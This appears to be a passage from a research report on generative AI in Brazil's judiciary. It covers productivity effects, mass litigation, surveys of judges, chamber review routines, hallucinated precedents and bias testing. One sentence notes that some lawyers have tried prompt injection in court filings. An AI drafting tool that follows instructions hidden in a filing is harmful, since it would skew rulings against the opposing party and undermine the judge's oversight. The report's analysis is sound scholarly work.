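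The researchers also checked quality by having a language model compare judgments from before and after the training. The model rated the later ones better 59% of the time. Two experienced lawyers reviewed its assessments of 90 pairs and agreed with them 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. The improvement is modest, but it gives some reassurance that the judges did not gain speed by writing worse rulings.

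If Brazilian courts achieved the same 6.3% increase, they would close about 2.8 million more cases a year. With new cases at their 2025 level, the backlog would then fall by about 9% in a year instead of 5%. This is only an illustration, and Brazilian judges may gain less because they already have clerks to draft for them. Still, it suggests that AI could plausibly help, and that courts that want this help should train people properly.

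### Whether AI also brings in more cases

AI can make lawsuits cheaper to file as well as to decide. A lawyer with a template and a list of clients can produce hundreds of similar petitions, and software reduces the work of adapting each one. Becker and Nogueira (2026), in *IA amplia litigância predatória e desafia Judiciário*, argue that AI has increased the production of serial lawsuits and pushed courts to find new ways to detect abuse. Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts*, based partly on research among law firms and in-house legal teams, describes companies answering automated consumer claims with automated defences.

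The number of new lawsuits has grown faster recently, rising by about 5% a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with an average of about 2.7% a year between 2009 and 2023. Comparing 2023 with 2025 is more reliable than looking at 2024 alone, because municipal elections in 2024 brought many additional cases to the electoral courts.

The recent growth in new cases coincides with the spread of generative AI, but the differences between courts fit that explanation less well. In 2024, new cases rose by 14.5% in the labour courts and only 3.3% in the state courts, which hear most consumer claims against private companies. If mass consumer litigation written with AI were the main cause, the state courts should have seen the larger rise. The long-run average also includes the pandemic, so some of the recent growth may be a recovery.

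Polls of lawyers cannot settle the question either, because a lawyer who uses AI every day may be filing more suits or writing the same number in less time. To link AI to the growth, researchers would need to know which petitions lawyers wrote with AI, or compare firms before and after they adopted it. The current data are consistent with AI adding to the courts' workload but do not establish that it has.

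### The caseload as a reason for central control

The possibility of AI-assisted mass litigation has given the CNJ another reason to use AI itself. In June 2026 it launched Atalaia, a platform designed to detect artificial claims, abusive conduct and mass litigation nationwide. At the launch, Edson Fachin, president of both the STF and the CNJ, called the 75 million pending cases a sign that the state's response was still inefficient and said AI would not replace judges, Brasil 247 reports.

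In its booklet for international readers, *The Justice 4.0 Program* (2025), the CNJ also presents its digital programme alongside a caseload of 7,210 cases per judge in 2023. Its own statistical report gives 4,300 pending cases per judge for 2024, so the 2023 figure probably also includes cases closed during the year. The Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) reports that many people see AI as the "holy grail" for excessive litigation.

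On a sociological reading, the caseload explains why courts want faster software and also justifies giving one body, the CNJ, the power to collect data from every court, approve tools and decide what counts as abnormal litigation. The CNJ's public statements fit this reading, but they do not prove that control is the motive. Some problems, such as the same lawyer filing nearly identical claims in several states, are visible only nationally. The CNJ's control is also incomplete, since courts planned to leave some of their AI projects out of its catalogue.

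Judging these systems by the backlog is risky. The number of pending cases would fall if Atalaia led judges to dismiss fraudulent suits, but also if it wrongly flagged genuine claims and judges dismissed those. The CNJ would need to check a sample of the flagged cases to know which had happened.

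## What surveys, interviews and documented errors show

By mid-2024, about half of the judges who answered a CNJ survey had tried generative AI, but only 13% had used it professionally. The CNJ emailed the questionnaire to every active judge and court employee and kept it open for a month. *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Maranhão, 2024) analyses the answers.

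### What judges and staff report

| | Judges | Court staff |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,681 (9.1% of all judges) | 16,844 (6.0% of all staff) |
| Had ever tried generative AI | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| Had used it professionally | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Thought it could help with routine work | 80.7% | 72.5% |
| Wanted training | 93.3% | 90.6% |

The second row includes private and academic use. About three quarters of those who had tried AI used it only rarely or occasionally, and most used free versions. About 70% of judges thought AI would be useful for finding case law, even though chatbots can invent precedents.

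With so few replies, the survey is a weak guide to the whole judiciary. People who are curious about AI are more likely to open a questionnaire about it, so the true level of use in 2024 may well have been lower. Maranhão argues that the survey has no selection bias because the respondents resembled all judges and staff in age and sex. But AI use also varies with other traits. Among judges who also teach, 64% had tried AI, compared with 47% of those who do not.

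Among the judges who had tried AI, 49% lacked confidence in the results and 33% found many errors or inaccuracies. Maranhão considers this a good sign, because people who distrust a tool are less prone to automation bias. He adds that frequent users notice more errors, but the CNJ's figures do not support this. Among staff, 34% of those who rarely used AI reported errors, as did 32% of those who always used it. Lack of confidence was less common among those who always used it (31%) than among those who rarely did (46%). Heavy users may trust AI more because they have learned to use it well, or because they have stopped looking for mistakes. The CNJ did not test whether respondents could spot errors, so its survey cannot show which explanation is right.

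### How many disclose their use

Maranhão also reports, apparently from misreading a chart, that about 85% of judges' clerks do not tell anyone at work that they use AI. The chart gives 83.1% of 1,681 answers, the same as the number of judges who replied. It seems that 1,397 judges said no clerk had told them about using AI, and 284 said one had. Many of the 1,397 may have had clerks who did not use it.

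The answers from the 2,623 staff who had used AI professionally are a better measure of undeclared use. More than a third said they had not told their immediate superior or that the question did not apply, which is still a lot but much less than 85%.

Of the 284 judges whose clerks had told them they used AI, 63% encouraged it and 18% began reviewing the work more carefully. Maranhão concludes that judges were encouraging AI without enough awareness of the need for control. However, the number of answers equals the number of judges, so a judge who did both could apparently report only one.

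The latest figures are from 2 December, when Motta (2026) reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* that judges' use of AI had surged and that only 5.5% systematically disclose it, according to CNJ data. The 5.5% is hard to interpret without the sample, response rate and question wording. If it refers to all judges and half of them use AI, for example, about 11% of users systematically disclose it. Judges who disclose a full AI draft but not a grammar check might also answer that they don't disclose their use "systematically".

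It is also unclear whom these judges inform. In 2024, the CNJ asked people whether they usually reported using AI, but did not specify whether this meant telling colleagues or the parties. If the new survey asked a similar question, its results would not measure how many rulings mention AI. The low figure suggests that parties cannot rely on voluntary disclosure to find out whether a judge used AI. It does not show that judges are breaking the rules, since the CNJ lets them choose whether to mention it.

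Surveys of courts reveal even less about what happens inside chambers. IT staff filled in 78.4% of the forms for the CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), which covers 51 courts. They would know which licences the court had bought, but not necessarily what a clerk pasted into a personal account. According to minutes published by the CNJ (2025), 44% of courts had no repository of prompts, the instructions that users give to AI, so staff there had no central place to compare the instructions behind different drafts.

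Judges' workload gives them a reason to accept drafts quickly. Linkezine's *Sobrecarga é o maior desafio do Judiciário para 96% dos juízes brasileiros* (2026) reports a survey in which 96% of judges named overload as one of the judiciary's main challenges, though the headline makes the stronger claim that it is the biggest. The survey did not measure how carefully judges read drafts.

*Pesquisa com 18 mil advogados revela opiniões sobre uso de IA* (Lopes, 2026) describes a study of 18,000 lawyers by the OAB, Stanford University and the Brazilian institute IDP. The researchers compared opinions before and after debates about using and regulating AI in legal practice. The study concerned lawyers' own work, so its results do not show what lawyers think of AI-drafted rulings.

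### Public attitudes to a robot judge

In *O mito do juiz robô*, an article in the journal of the Paraná state court's judicial school, the judges Salmoria and Brasil Júnior argue that replacing judges with AI would weaken public trust in the courts. Their data on public attitudes come from a US experiment that Yalcin and colleagues published in 2023.

Yalcin and colleagues recruited 1,822 people online for a small payment and asked them to imagine going through a divorce. Some read that a human judge would decide the case, and others that an algorithm would. The researchers also varied whether the dispute was simple, technically difficult because of how the property had to be divided, or emotionally difficult because of a spouse's mental health.

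In the first of two experiments, participants gave the human judge an average trust score of 6.64 and the algorithm 5.71. Their willingness to take the case to court was 8.39 out of 10 with a human judge and 5.61 with an algorithm. They recognised that the algorithm would be faster and cheaper but still trusted it less, especially in emotional cases, though the gap was smaller in technical disputes.

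These results support keeping human judges, but they reveal little about current practice in Brazil. Participants compared a human with a robot judge, whereas Brazilian litigants get a human judge who may have used an AI draft. The experiment also did not test how people react when a judge discloses using AI, so it cannot confirm Ferrari's concern that compulsory disclosure would make such rulings seem less legitimate.

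### How chambers check AI drafts

Interviews show more clearly how judges and clerks divide the work with AI. Galf spoke to several of them for the newspaper Folha in June 2026, and their routines differ most in when the judge forms a view of the case.

Guilherme Madeira Dezem, a São Paulo state judge, reads the file and decides the case before he gives any instructions to Claude, an AI model he pays for himself. He then has Claude write a draft based on one of his earlier rulings, and he revises it. He refuses to discuss the merits with AI before deciding because he thinks it would bias him.

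This sequence should reduce automation bias, because the judge already has a conclusion to compare with the draft. Some risk remains, because AI can produce fluent reasons for either side. A judge who writes the reasons personally may discover halfway through that they do not support the result, but one who delegates the writing may miss the problem. Madeira Dezem's revision therefore has to cover weak reasoning as well as factual mistakes.

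Corcioli, the judge who moved to a civil court expecting to use AI, has his whole team use Gemini with a shared prompt. He has refined the prompt to include the points to examine in different types of case and the positions he usually takes. In complex cases, he analyses the file before talking to the AI, and generally gives it some direction. In repetitive cases, he sometimes enters only the general prompt, and he and his staff then check the draft against the file.

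The second routine carries more risk of automation bias because the draft comes before the judge has looked closely at the case. The risk grows with repetition. If the first fifty drafts are right, a clerk will probably read the next one less carefully, and that may be the case in which the customer denies signing the contract. But the shared prompt applies positions that the judge has chosen, and the team can correct a recurring fault in one place.

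Corcioli's routine is also hard to place in the CNJ's risk classes because Resolution 615 does not settle whether standing instructions count as the judge's directions on the merits of each new case.

Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge in Guarulhos, encourages her staff to generally avoid AI. If they use it, they must tell her what for. She knows each person's weaknesses and therefore what to check in their work, whereas AI text can look good and still be made up. Polished prose removes some of the signs that would alert an experienced reader. She also says her court's caseload is not especially large, which allows what she calls more artisanal work. Her approach might be hard to copy in a court with thousands of similar claims.

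Two anonymous clerks describe what happens when these precautions fail. One, who works for a state judge who encourages AI, says a colleague's output rose sharply, but so did the errors, and their superior did not review the drafts attentively. He also came across a ruling that named witnesses who were not part of the case. The chamber corrected it only after a party complained.

The other clerk works in the interior of Minas Gerais, where the state court has its own drafting tool. Rafael Niepce, the judge who heads the court's AI committee, says the tool records who used it, in which case and with what instructions. The clerk says his chamber has kept using private tools such as ChatGPT without declaring it. The official tool's log cannot record that use, so an audit could find a chamber's records in order and still miss most of its AI drafts.

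Careful checking also matters because some lawyers have tried prompt injection in their filings.

Galf's interviews show that these practices exist, but not how common they are. Judges who describe their methods under their own names are probably more careful than average, and clerks who ask for anonymity often have complaints.

### The invented precedents and the 969 decisions

The best-known Brazilian error came to light in 2023. A clerk used ChatGPT to help draft a ruling for a federal judge in the First Region, which covers much of the north and centre of the country. The draft cited STJ precedents that did not exist, and the judge signed it. The losing side's lawyer could not find the precedents and alerted the court. The judge called it a mistake caused by overwork and said a clerk had written the passage. The CNJ opened an inquiry. Accounts of the case differ on some details, including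 the outcome.

Human review failed at two points in this case, because the clerk trusted the chatbot and the judge trusted the clerk. Either could have found the mistake by searching the STJ's website, which takes no technical knowledge. The lawyer could find it without knowing that AI was involved. This supports Andrade and Girão's view that the written reasons are enough, but an invented precedent is much easier to expose than an omitted one.

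In the second case, a state judge in Maranhão, in the north-east, came under investigation after going from about 80 decisions a month to 969. Over 22 working days, that is about 44 a day, or one every 11 minutes in an eight-hour day with no hearings or other work. The earlier rate would have allowed more than two hours per decision.

Eleven minutes is too short to read a contested file and check a draft properly. It could be enough for a batch of nearly identical cases if staff had already grouped them and the judge had settled the legal question. The total justifies an investigation but does not prove that the judge failed to read the rulings. Investigators would need to know how many of the rulings were routine orders, how much their texts overlapped and whether the judge had opened the files.

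There appears to be no reliable count of rulings annulled because of AI errors in 2025 and 2026, which makes annulments hard to use as an objective measure of harm. An appeal court can annul a ruling for missing reasons or false citations without establishing whether AI was used to write it. It can also correct the result without annulling the ruling. Counting appeal judgments that mention "artificial intelligence" would miss many errors and include cases where a party had only alleged AI use.

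Researchers cannot calculate an error rate from the known cases either, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted rulings courts have issued or how many of them anyone has checked. Nor can they tell from these cases whether AI makes courts less accurate, since clerks also made mistakes before they used chatbots. To find out, the CNJ could use the courts' logs to draw a random sample of AI-assisted rulings and have reviewers compare them with similar rulings written without AI.

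### Algorithmic bias

AI could discriminate because models learn from past text, including past rulings, and may reproduce the prejudices in it. Salmoria and Brasil Júnior argue that a system trained only on case law that denied women full autonomy would probably suggest similar decisions. They also warn of a herd effect, in which overloaded or inexperienced judges follow the software's suggestions and make the case law more rigid.

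Their evidence of actual discrimination comes from abroad. In the United States, studies of COMPAS, a system that estimates the risk of reoffending, found that it rated black people as higher risk than white people with similar records. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare and tax fraud, concentrating on poor and immigrant neighbourhoods. A Dutch court declared the system illegal in 2020.

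COMPAS and SyRI used predictive AI to assess people, which Brazil's drafting tools do not do. The two systems are good reasons to test the Brazilian tools, but they do not show that those tools discriminate.

No one appears to have published a test of whether language models treat parties in Brazilian court cases differently by race, sex or income. Researchers could run one fairly easily by giving a model the same file many times, changing only the party's name, sex or neighbourhood, and comparing the proposed outcomes and amounts of compensation. They would also need to test summaries, because a model might propose the same result for everyone but describe a poor claimant's evidence more sceptically.

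A biased draft harms a party only if it influences the ruling, but there appear to be no published experiments on how AI drafts affect Brazilian judges or clerks. The closest evidence comes from other countries. In a 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that AI aids had modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is evidence that judges don't automatically follow a machine's suggestions.

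Drafting tools may have a larger effect than pretrial aids. A typical pretrial aid gives the judge a risk score, which is easy to ignore. A draft ruling supplies a conclusion and the reasons for it, and a judge who rejects it has to find time to write another. An experiment could measure this effect by giving Brazilian judges the same case file, planting an error in the draft that some of them receive, and counting how many sign it.
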